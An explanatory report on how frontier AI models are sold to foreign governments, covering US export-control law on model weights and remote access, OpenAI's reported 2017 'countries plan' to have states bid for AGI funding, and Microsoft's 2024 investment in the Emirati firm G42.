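# How AI companies decide whether to sell frontier models to foreign governments

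## What is sold to foreign governments and who can stop a sale

The companies that make the most capable AI models, most of them American or Chinese, choose which foreign governments may use them, within limits that their own governments set. In February 2025 the American company OpenAI announced that it would supply a version of ChatGPT to Estonia's secondary schools under an agreement with the Estonian government. In September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced that it would stop serving any firm majority-owned by companies from China or another country Anthropic does not support, wherever that firm does business.

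A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Governments rarely buy the model itself. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy can run it without the company that made it. Estonia's pupils, for example, got a login, while the weights stayed on servers under OpenAI's control, so OpenAI can change or withdraw the model behind the login.

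### Five forms of sale

The table lists the usual forms of sale and the control the company keeps in each. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model over the internet.

| Form of sale | What the company can still see | What it can change | How it can end the use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary account | Prompts, answers, payment details | The model, its filters, the terms | Close the account |
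| API access | Requests, unless the contract limits logging | The model, its filters, usage limits | Revoke the customer's key |
| Resale through a cloud provider | Often little beyond total usage | The model version, with the provider's help | Ask the provider to cut the customer off |
| Hosting in the customer's country | Anything from everything to nothing, depending on who runs the site | Updates, if the site has a connection | Shut it down remotely, if the company runs it |
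| Copy of the weights | Nothing | Nothing | Sue |

A company can see what the user of an ordinary account types but knows little about who that user is. A civil servant, for example, can sign up with a private email address. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the US government told Anthropic in June 2026 to keep two models from foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspended both models worldwide because it could not screen its users by nationality. Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' notes, reported that Anthropic then changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship.

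API customers are often firms that build the model into their own products, so the AI company knows the firm but not the people who use the product. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* warned businesses that foreign employees, contractors and affiliates may reach a model indirectly, because a business's systems can forward their requests automatically. A foreign ministry could be using a frontier model this way without anyone at the ministry or the AI company having decided that it should.

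Amazon, Microsoft and Google also resell other companies' models from their own data centres. The cloud provider signs the contract, sends the bill and keeps the records. Amazon has promised customers of Bedrock, its service for renting models, that it does not pass their prompts to the models' makers. That promise will appeal to a defence ministry, but it leaves the maker relying on Amazon to notice abuse. Providers may not notice much of it either. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, recorded one company's statement that a cloud provider could not see the application a customer was running (BIS 2009).

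Arrangements for hosting a model in the customer's country vary the most. If the company runs the data centre, the arrangement is API access from a nearer server. Google, by contrast, sells a version of its cloud that can run its Gemini models with no connection to the internet or to Google. This isolation suits an intelligence service, but it prevents Google from monitoring how the model is used. In both arrangements, a copy of the weights is within the jurisdiction of the host state's police and courts, so the company has to trust the host state as well as the contract.

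Hosting also needs chips, and US law favours the arrangement that leaves the company more control. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American company's own data centre in Singapore can therefore receive these chips without the licence that a Singaporean state data centre would need.

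Handing over a model's weights is close to irreversible. The company can sue if the customer breaks the licence, but only if it finds out and a court will hear the case against a foreign state. With an open-weight model, which anyone may download, the company may have no customer to sue because it never learns who has the model.

### Kinds of buyer

Sales to a ministry of education or finance are easy to decide on. The ministry would use the model for drafting, translation and code, and the most likely harm is a data leak or a bad decision. But ministries share systems, so a model sold to one could also be used by the interior ministry, which usually runs the police.

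US rules single out armies and intelligence services. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, BIS can require a licence for any item under its rules if it finds an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a "military-intelligence" user in certain countries, including China and Russia.

State-owned firms are harder to spot as government customers, because a national oil company or telecoms operator signs the same kind of contract as any commercial buyer. An AI company may never apply its rules on government customers unless somebody asks who owns the firm.

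Some states can also compel private firms to help them. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. A Chinese firm may never receive such a demand, but if it does, an American supplier is unlikely to hear of it. Governments and companies therefore use ownership as a stand-in for control. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the November 2026 chip rule covers companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Iran or North Korea. Anthropic's rule is similar. The test is crude because it covers a shoe retailer as well as a weapons contractor, and because a threshold of one half misses a firm in which Chinese companies hold 49%.

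The form of a sale can also determine whether the buyer's identity matters legally. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) addressed whether a company needed a licence to let certain foreign governments use a category of restricted encryption software on a server in the United States. BIS answered that it did not, because the government users only sent in data and got processed data back. The software never left the server, so nobody had exported it.

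### Three layers of decision

A proposed sale must first comply with the law of the company's home country. For American companies this is mainly export control law, which requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers it through the Export Administration Regulations, which also cover some services. As BIS explained in 2009, an American may not knowingly give direct help to a chemical or biological weapons programme anywhere, even through a service that is not itself an export. "Knowingly" includes being aware of a high probability that the service would help such a programme. A company that sold model access to a laboratory in one of these programmes could therefore break the law even if it sent the laboratory no files.

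BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter that names the item covered. It does not have to publish the letter. The June 2026 order to Anthropic took this form.

The Treasury Department runs sanctions separately from export controls, under a different statute. Sanctions forbid dealings with named countries, firms and people, and can cover services that export controls do not. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already extend to certain cloud services. A licence from one department does not replace a licence required by the other.

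If the law permits a sale, the company then applies its own rules. A supported-country list names the places where customers may use the service, and an ownership rule also excludes firms controlled by an unsupported country. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with the model. Some companies also have safety policies that require stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds. These policies may lead a company to release a model to selected users before the general public. The company's rules can only narrow what the law allows, and the company can rewrite them or waive them for a customer it trusts. In June 2024 Anthropic announced contractual exceptions to its usage policy for selected government agencies.

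Executives and the board decide cases that neither the law nor the written policy settles, such as a data centre abroad, a first contract with a foreign army, or a sale to a country that is not on any list. Executives negotiate these deals, and boards differ widely in how much they see and what they can block.

Suppliers can also stop a sale. Under the November 2026 rule, a chip supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-owned companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is low, roughly the power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Katten adds that the rule also covers data-centre customers who train or provide models for such companies. The data centre's operator might therefore ask an AI company that rents space there about its Chinese clients.

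### Whether remote use is an export

Most sales to foreign governments involve remote use, so it matters a great deal whether export control covers it. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) gives two main meanings of "export". One is a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. The other is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export because the rule treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The deemed export rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents and certain "protected individuals", according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*.

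If an American laboratory lets a Chinese engineer on a work visa copy its newest model's weights in San Francisco, it has exported them to China, provided the weights count as technology. According to the Harvard Law Review, they probably do. Under a licence requirement, the same would apply if the laboratory let a visiting official from a foreign ministry copy them.

A prompt and its answer are much harder to fit into these definitions. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether the export would be the weights, the act of running the model, or the capability itself.

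For years BIS had a fairly settled view that cloud services fell outside the export rules. Its 2009 opinion held that providing computing capacity was not subject to those rules, because the provider ships the user no commodity, software or technology, and that the provider had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. Mondaq counts three such opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, on which industry has widely relied. Congress has seemed to share the view, since a bill called the Remote Access Security Act would give BIS power over remote access. BIS itself had pressed for the bill, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, but Congress has not passed it.

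In June 2026 Commerce nevertheless required a licence for access to two Anthropic models. The Harvard Law Review article addresses two possible defences of that position. One is based on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. If a foreign laboratory can rebuild much of a model by asking it enough questions, then giving the laboratory access amounts to releasing the model slowly. The article responds by pointing to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can, with effort, work back from object code to source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. This reply works well for a foreigner using a model in Boston. It is weaker for one in Beijing, because the exclusion appears only in the deemed-export clause, and sending code abroad can be an export whatever its form. A better reply in that case is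 that the user receives an answer and no part of the model.

The other defence concerns the model's answers. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a particular answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. Homeland Security News Wire takes a similar view of some outputs, case by case. This seems the stronger argument. The BIS opinions concerned customers who ran their own programs on rented machines or used ordinary software on someone else's server, and in 2014 BIS noted that such cases might still involve an export of technology. A model that writes out a working method for breaking into a network gives the customer information they did not have. But the argument supports a control on certain answers, not on the whole model, and Commerce did not identify the controlled items that Anthropic's models would help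 anyone to develop. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June 2026 to set the letter aside, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its statutory power.

BIS has since worked around the problem for chips with the November 2026 rule, which applies to the hardware. If a data centre's owner starts serving Chinese companies above the limit, BIS counts the change of use as a transfer of the chips, which needs a licence. WilmerHale doubts whether the statute supports all of this.

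### The 2025 rule on model weights

The United States did once write a general export control for model weights, though it never enforced it. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips. It also created a new category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models, meaning models whose makers do not publish the weights. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) sets out how it would have worked:

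- The control applied to closed models whose training took 10^26 computational operations or more.
- Open-weight models were exempt. So were closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, even above the threshold.
- Companies with headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries could move weights without a licence to anywhere except a country under an arms embargo.
- BIS would set security conditions for storing the most advanced models abroad.

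The third provision matters most for sales to governments. BIS described it as an exception for deployments by American and allied companies. An American company could therefore have hosted its own model in Kenya, for example, without a licence, but a Kenyan state firm would have needed one to get its own copy. The rule would thus have required a licence roughly when a company gave up practical control of its model by handing over a copy.

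The exemption tied to open-weight models would also have narrowed the control as those models improved. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in July 2026 US government evaluators judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, comparable overall to an American model from about six months earlier. With a gap that size, the rule would have covered only American models from roughly the last six months.

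Commerce announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The Trump administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. 4E091 stayed on the books until the November 2026 rule removed it, although some accounts date the rescission to the announcement. So American companies have never had to work under a standing control written for model weights. Embargoes, sanctions and the threat of a letter from BIS still apply, but otherwise the company decides whether to hand over a copy.

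### The case for selling and the case against

BIS warned in the press release announcing the 2025 rule that advanced models could help people develop chemical or biological weapons, mount cyberattacks and run mass surveillance. It also said that humanity could not get the full benefit of AI unless allies and partners took part.

The first argument for selling is that foreign schools, hospitals and tax offices have the same uses for a good model as American ones do. A foreign government that defends its networks with one also makes those who connect to it safer. Sales bring in money, which pays for the next model. The most influential argument in Washington is that if American companies refuse to sell, the customer will use Chinese models instead. There is some evidence for this. In mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests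 to many different models, according to National Law Review. But OpenRouter's users are largely software developers, so their choices are weak evidence of what a defence ministry would buy. If a customer does download Chinese weights, no American company can monitor it or cut it off.

The arguments against selling are that the buyer may be a rival or may pass the model to one, that a government may use it against its own people, and that the model's capabilities can leak. Refusing a sale reduces some of these dangers more than others. When a model is used to find unknown flaws in software, most of its value may come from a six-month lead, because defenders can use that time to make repairs. Withholding the newest model from a hostile army could therefore matter a good deal. Reading and sorting citizens' messages does not require the newest model, and a police ministry can do it with one it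 downloads for free. Refusing to sell to that ministry keeps the company from taking part but probably does not stop the surveillance. Refusing a government contract also does little to prevent distillation, which is training another model on the first one's outputs, because people working for that government can still get access through ordinary accounts.

The two sides also disagree about the form of the sale. A company and its home government see a risky sale as tolerable because they can cut the customer off. That power gives the customer a reason to ask for hosting at home or a copy of the weights, or to go to a Chinese laboratory that gives its weights away. At the G7 summit in June 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that build on them, National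 Law Review reports.

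## OpenAI's 2017 "countries plan"

In 2017 OpenAI had nothing that a government could buy. It was a small nonprofit laboratory, founded two years earlier as a counterweight to Google. It aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do, and its leaders were finding that this would cost far more than they had expected. Some of them discussed raising the money from national governments, possibly including China's and Russia's. No account describes a sale resulting from these discussions, and the people involved still disagree about how serious the idea was.

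### The New Yorker's account

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the countries plan in an April 2026 New Yorker article about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to the article, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic, hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as a policy and ethics adviser in 2017. Hedley gave executives a presentation on how to avoid an AI arms race. He suggested a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body, something like NATO.

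Greg Brockman, a co-founder who is now OpenAI's president, did not see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. According to interviews and records from the time, Brockman proposed instead that OpenAI play world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps by starting a bidding war. Hedley understood the reasoning to be that this had worked for nuclear weapons. He was appalled, and said nobody in the discussion disputed his summary of the idea, which was that AI might be the most destructive technology ever invented, so "what if we sold it to Putin?"

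Inside OpenAI the idea became known as the "countries plan". Hedley hoped it would die, as most brainstorming ideas do, but Farrow and Marantz found that executives grew keener on it. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said that Brockman wanted "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding" (also quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*). Clark added that this would make refusing to pay "kind of dangerous". Someone presented the plan at a company meeting, where a junior researcher thought it insane, and executives discussed it with at least one potential donor. The executives gave up the plan after several employees talked about quitting.

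The Atlantic published its own account in the autumn of 2026, which the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 summarised in *AI技術險賣給中俄！OpenAI黑歷史曝光 阿莫戴出走催生Anthropic*. In this account, Brockman devised the plan with his fellow founder Ilya Sutskever. It began as an international consortium to share the benefits of AGI and manage its risks, then became an auction in which the American, Chinese and Russian governments would bid for rights to technology that OpenAI had yet to build. The two founders reportedly reasoned that OpenAI might one day have to hand powerful technology to leaders like Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin anyway, so it might as well accept their money while it needed funding.

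That argument is weak even on its own terms. In 2017 neither Xi nor Putin could compel a San Francisco company to do anything, and only the American government could. Selling early would also have given up whatever time OpenAI had to prepare for such pressure. According to the Atlantic, Amodei objected that the plan would worsen an arms race, help governments abuse human rights and damage OpenAI's moral standing.

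### What Brockman and OpenAI say

OpenAI called The New Yorker's description "ridiculous". According to PC Gamer, the company says people at most "batted around" high-level ideas for encouraging cooperation between nations. Brockman also denies that he meant to auction AI to hostile powers and remembers a more collaborative scheme.

Marantz discussed these denials on the podcast Offline, in an episode transcribed as StationLM's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies* (2026). He said basically everyone in the room agrees that some version of the plan existed, though they remember it differently. In one version he heard about, every major country would get an equivalent arsenal so that none would dare attack another. He thought experts on nuclear deterrence would find flaws in the analogy. An obvious one is that no private company has ever owned nuclear weapons and taken bids for them.

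The two accounts differ less than the word "ridiculous" suggests. If the Atlantic has the order right, the consortium idea came first and the auction idea later, and Brockman could sincerely remember one while Hedley remembers the other. They still disagree about how far the executives went with the auction. The blogger thezvi, who thought The New Yorker's article mostly fair, was not persuaded in *OpenAI #16* that the plan was unserious. The company meeting and the conversation with a donor support him. People do test half-formed ideas on donors, but they don't usually present an idea to the whole staff if they regard it as a joke.

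### Aschenbrenner's earlier claim

The outline of the story had come out almost two years earlier. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Leopold Aschenbrenner*), Leopold Aschenbrenner said he had heard from multiple people that OpenAI's leaders once had a plan to fund and sell AGI through a bidding war between the United States, China and Russia. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, until the company fired him that year. He said his account was "not from my time at OpenAI, and I haven't seen the memo".

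Aschenbrenner brought up the countries plan while arguing about data centres in the Middle East. Supporters of building them there usually say that the customer will otherwise turn to China. Aschenbrenner found this suspiciously familiar, because a seller who wants a bidding war would tell each side the same thing about the other.

OpenAI did not answer the specific claim at the time. Al-Sibai reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War* that the company told Business Insider it shared Aschenbrenner's commitment to safe AGI but disagreed with his characterisation of its work. Al-Sibai had asked about the bidding war separately. OpenAI and Aschenbrenner also disagreed about his dismissal. He said the company accused him of leaking a document that he had shared with outside researchers, and he connected the firing to a memo he had written about Chinese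 espionage.

### How good the evidence is

The records from 2017 should be the best evidence, because later rivalries cannot have influenced them. PC Gamer notes that The New Yorker reviewed documents from the time. But the widely repeated statements from Hedley, Clark and the junior researcher are recollections, and most readers will have to rely on the reporters' account of the documents.

Hedley and Clark spoke under their own names, which makes their accounts much more credible, but both have reasons to remember the plan at its worst. Hedley had proposed the idea that Brockman dismissed, and Clark now works for Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor. Marantz said that he and Farrow were wary of competitors using them to smear rivals, and that they were confident in this part of the article. Brockman has the opposite bias because he is still OpenAI's president.

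Aschenbrenner made clear that his account is hearsay. It matches the later reporting on the three governments and the bidding, but he may have talked to the same people as Farrow and Marantz, so it isn't independent confirmation. It does show that the story was circulating by 2024, so nobody made it up for the 2026 article.

None of them claims that OpenAI approached Beijing or Moscow, and Marantz stressed that he was describing hypotheticals. The accounts also don't give a price or a form of sale, so it is unclear how much control OpenAI would have kept.

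### The funding game

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by making a certain choice whatever the other does, yet if both make it, both end up worse off than if neither had. A small example can test Clark's description. Two rival states each decide whether to fund the company. The numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have used any. Higher numbers are better for the state and already account for what it pays.

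| | State B declines | State B funds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **State A declines** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **State A funds** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If State A expects State B to decline, A gets 4 by funding and 3 by declining, so it funds. If A expects B to fund, A gets 1 by funding and 0 by declining, so it still funds. B reasons the same way, so both fund and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had declined.

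OpenAI collects nothing if both states decline and two payments if both fund. The states' combined total falls from 6 to 4 with the first payment and to 2 with the second. Because each state does exactly 1 point better by funding in every comparison above, OpenAI could also charge each almost 1 point more and both would still pay. They would finish barely above 0, the payoff for a state that declines while its rival funds.

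Clark's remark about danger suggests a harsher version. Suppose being left out is a disaster, worth −3 instead of 0, and OpenAI raises its price by 2 points. A lone buyer now gets 2, and if both buy they get −1 each. A state that expects its rival to decline should also decline, since it gets 3 rather than 2, but a state that expects its rival to pay should also pay, since it gets −1 rather than −3. The best choice now depends on what each government believes the other will do, so the seller's main task is to persuade each of them that the other is about to pay.

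In the summer of 2017, Altman made a roughly similar pitch to US intelligence officials. According to the passages of The New Yorker's article that thezvi quotes, he told them that China had begun an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. When asked for evidence, he said he had heard things. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan* that an official who looked into the claim concluded it was a sales pitch. Altman says he doesn't recall describing China's efforts in exactly that way. The pitch concerned a Chinese project rather than a Chinese bid for OpenAI, but it relied on the same fear of being second.

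Brockman and his critics disagree mostly about the value of the bottom-right cell. If both states fund a consortium that shares the benefits and keeps the peace, that cell might be worth 5 to each. Funding would still be each state's best choice, and both would be better off, so there would be no dilemma and little to object to. Amodei's arms-race objection amounts to saying that the cell is worth very little. His point about human rights does not fit in the table, because the people whom a purchasing government might spy on or imprison are not among the players.

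### What would break the game

The two states could agree not to pay, but each would gain 1 point by breaking the agreement. A penalty worth more than 1 point would remove that incentive. Repetition can also sustain the agreement. Suppose the states choose again every year, each stops cooperating for good once the other has paid, and each values next year's points at a fraction *d* of this year's. Keeping the agreement is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, or 3/(1 − *d*). Breaking it is worth 4 once and 1 in every later year, or 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). The agreement holds if *d* is at least one third, so the governments would not need to be very patient.

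This reasoning fits AGI poorly, though. If the first state to get it gains a permanent advantage, there may be no later years in which to punish it. Secret payments would also be a problem, and a third state would make it harder to tell who cheated. Still, Hedley's proposal was meant to lead to something like an international agreement. An auction would have paid well only if efforts like his had failed, so OpenAI could not easily have pursued both.

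A state might also build its own model. Suppose State A can do this well enough that being left out by OpenAI hurts it less, raising its payoff from 0 to 2. When B funds, A now gets 2 by declining and 1 by funding, so it declines. B, which has no programme of its own, still funds. OpenAI then has one customer and no effective threat against the other. This was plausible in 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Theft would have a similar effect. Aschenbrenner told Patel that stealing an AI company's secrets was extremely easy, and a government that expects to steal a model has little reason to bid for it.

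Unlike China and Russia, the United States could also have taken control of the company, so it did not need to outbid them. Foreign bidders would have anticipated this, and a promise to deliver AGI to China would have been worth less if the US government could block it.

Finally, the American government could have forbidden the sale through export controls or sanctions, leaving State B unable to buy. If State A were the United States, it would then get a payoff of 3 by declining, with no risk of getting 0. It might still fund OpenAI to get the 4, but for advantage rather than out of fear. OpenAI would keep a possible sponsor but could no longer hold an auction. No export control written for model weights existed in 2017, but the Commerce Department could have tried to impose one by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

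So the plan needed governments that could neither trust one another nor build a model themselves, and a US government that would not intervene. The last condition was the least likely to be met, because it is hard to imagine any American administration letting OpenAI accept Russian bids for a technology that OpenAI's executives compared to nuclear weapons.

### Why the executives gave it up

Employees, rather than any of these obstacles, seem to have stopped the plan, according to The New Yorker. Hedley said that Altman "would lose staff", and that this always mattered more to him than the chance of a war between great powers. The risk of losing staff is easy to believe, because OpenAI's early engineers had taken large pay cuts to join a nonprofit with a noble purpose and could have found better-paid work at Google almost at once. The claim about Altman's priorities deserves some caution,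 since it is Hedley's reading of another man's motives.

According to 聯合新聞網, The Atlantic instead says the plan lapsed because Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI. Microsoft made its first investment, of $1 billion, in July 2019. If the executives had already backed down by then, the investment could not have stopped them, though it would have removed the temptation to try again. Both explanations could be partly true.

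Neither explanation involves a rule or a board vote. OpenAI's articles of incorporation did require it to benefit humanity, but that duty was so broad that Brockman could have argued it required a consortium of nations. In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter that promised to avoid enabling uses of AGI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. The charter could have given opponents of an auction a stronger argument if it had existed earlier.

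Employees can check a plan like this by threatening to resign, but only if they know about it. In this case they heard about it at a company meeting. A sale that three executives negotiated under a confidentiality agreement would not have met the same resistance. The employees must also be hard to replace and able to afford to leave. OpenAI is now much larger and, according to Inc. Russia, is preparing to sell shares to the public, so an employee who resigns may be giving up a fortune, though some have already made a fortune and can leave whenever they like.

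Employees are more likely to threaten to quit over a plan that is obviously disgusting, such as selling AGI to Putin, than over a data centre for a friendly monarchy, even if the data centre turned out to do more harm. The threat also weakens once people carry it out. Amodei and Clark left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. 聯合新聞網 reports that the countries plan was one of the things that had made Amodei distrust OpenAI's leaders. After they left, neither was at OpenAI to object to a similar plan.

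### Whether it is fair to hold the plan against OpenAI now

Most companies would look bad if a former employee described the worst idea of their second year. OpenAI signed nothing with any of these governments. As far as anyone has reported, it had no product and no lawyers specialising in export control, and Sutskever has since left. Its public position is also very different now. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI describes its aim as "democratic AI" and reports banning two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Its list of supported countries and American law are much better guides to whether it would sell to a rival state today than a meeting in 2017.

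The countries plan is evidence of how OpenAI's leaders reason when they need money. Altman and Brockman still run the company, and it needs far more money than it did then. Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, discuss the plan together with Altman's dealings in the Gulf as a matter of national security. The two are less closely linked than this suggests. OpenAI's programme for helping other countries build AI infrastructure had its first pilot in the United Arab Emirates, according to Fortune (2025), but it does not invite rival powers to bid against each other. The argument Aschenbrenner noticed does carry over. It is sometimes true, but a company that profits from the sale is badly placed to judge when.

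OpenAI has also moved towards Hedley's position, at least in what it proposes. In May 2023 it publicly suggested a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to oversee the most advanced AI. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Altman raised the idea again with employees in the autumn of 2026, as one of three possible futures for AI. Another was a merger of the leading laboratories into one organisation that would supply models to its member countries, which resembles the consortium that the countries plan is supposed to have started as. Inc. Russia's summary of the report adds that Altman complained that there were few workable proposals for slowing AI development, and said that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind its rivals for now. Brockman had made much the same objection to Hedley in 2017.

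## Microsoft's investment in G42, 2024

In April 2024 Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates (UAE). Three months earlier a senior congressman had asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42 because of its ties to China. Microsoft tried to address those ties through a contract under which G42 would give up Chinese technology and accept limits on its conduct in return for American technology.

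### Who controls G42

G42's subsidiaries build data centres, run cloud services and work on the UAE's genome-sequencing project. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. He also oversees several Emirati sovereign wealth funds, according to *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a January 2025 report by the Washington think tank CSIS.

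G42 has private shareholders. The American investment firm Silver Lake paid about $800 million for a minority stake in 2021, and EnterpriseAM describes G42 as backed by International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate that Tahnoun also chairs. But Microsoft calls G42 "the UAE's sovereign AI company". G42 signs contracts like an ordinary business, but companies that sell to it are dealing with Tahnoun, who is in charge of the state's security.

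In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider G42 for the Entity List (*Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military*, 2024). Americans need a licence to send controlled goods to the foreign organisations on this list. According to SpaceWar, Gallagher wrote that G42 had active relationships with two blacklisted Chinese companies, the telecoms firm Huawei and the genetics firm BGI. He also accused G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, of running or belonging to a network of companies that helped the Chinese military. Xiao gave up his American citizenship for an Emirati one.

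Gallagher worried about research as well as equipment. G42 had signed a partnership with Petuum, an American AI laboratory backed early on by the Chinese company Tencent, according to the letter on The Cipher Brief. Petuum's founder and Xiao both held leadership posts at an AI university in Abu Dhabi that worked with Chinese universities subject to US export controls.

Removing Huawei's equipment would not address a separate concern about how the UAE might use AI at home. CSIS cites a Wired article about DarkMatter, a state-controlled Emirati firm that spied on journalists and human rights activists. DarkMatter dissolved after a scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed much of it.

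### What Microsoft announced

Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, whose size it did not disclose, and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure. The companies also promised to support a $1 billion fund for developers but did not say who would pay for it.

G42 executives told CSIS that they had wanted a partnership with Microsoft, not its money, but Microsoft had commercial reasons to invest. Emirati law generally requires health data to stay in the country, so a cloud provider with local data centres has customers who can't easily go elsewhere. G42 was also a customer that would help sell American AI to other states, because it had contacts in governments that Microsoft wanted to reach. In May 2024 the two companies announced an initial $1 billion investment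 in Kenya, including a data centre that would run Azure and serve the Kenyan government.

The deal had two phases. In the first, Microsoft would restrict sensitive technology. The second would involve export-restricted chips and model weights, according to The Japan Times (2024), and would need the Commerce Department's approval.

### The conditions

Despite its name, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement is a contract between two companies, Microsoft and G42. Each company gave security assurances to its home government, but the American and Emirati governments had no direct agreement about the technology, according to a Reuters interview with Smith in Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024). The companies had not yet published the safeguards. In November 2025 Microsoft listed the subjects the agreement covers, including physical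 security, export controls, data protection and customer checks, but did not publish the clauses. Most of what outsiders know comes from executives' interviews and press reports.

G42 had to remove Chinese equipment, including Huawei's, from its operations, according to a New York Times report cited by Fast Company Middle East. A G42 representative told CSIS that the company had scrapped hardware worth between $1.7 billion and $2 billion, though a representative admitted that a good part of it had already lost much of its value. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove and throw away Huawei equipment. This is more direct evidence than exists for any other condition, but it comes from Microsoft employees, and Microsoft needed Washington to believe them.

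G42 also says it sold its shares in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and two other Chinese technology firms in November 2023, before the deal and Gallagher's letter. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that the holdings had gone to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm that Tahnoun oversees. If so, Tahnoun, G42's chairman, still oversaw the ByteDance stake after G42 sold it.

G42 removed Huawei's equipment, but its business partners could keep buying it. The Emirati telecoms company e& owned 40% of Khazna, the firm that builds Microsoft's data centres in the UAE, according to CSIS, and G42 owned the rest. In February 2024 e& signed a memorandum with Huawei on energy-efficient networks that also covered e&'s own data centres.

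Microsoft executives told Reuters that G42 would have to identify who was using Microsoft's technology and keep Chinese firms from training AI models with it. US regulators had only proposed a similar rule, so the contract went further than the law required. The executives did not say whether Chinese firms could use finished models through G42. One G42 executive complained to CSIS that the cost of compliance was driving customers to less strict competitors, which is weak evidence that G42 took the checks seriously.

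The deal reportedly forbids G42 to use Microsoft's services or chips for surveillance and requires it to ask Microsoft before sharing the technology with other governments or armies. CSIS cites the news site Semafor for both terms. The surveillance ban would be hard to police. G42's software encrypts customers' data on Azure so that a foreign government can't read it even if it compels Microsoft to hand it over. Microsoft presumably can't read the data to check for surveillance either.

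Smith told Reuters that the companies had not worked out how to protect model weights. Nobody could encrypt them while a model was running, and he thought the promising methods were at least a year away. One alternative was a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data centre with its own entry restrictions. American law did not restrict the export of AI models at the time, so a limit on weights would have had to come from the contract or from the Commerce Department's power over the chips needed to run them.

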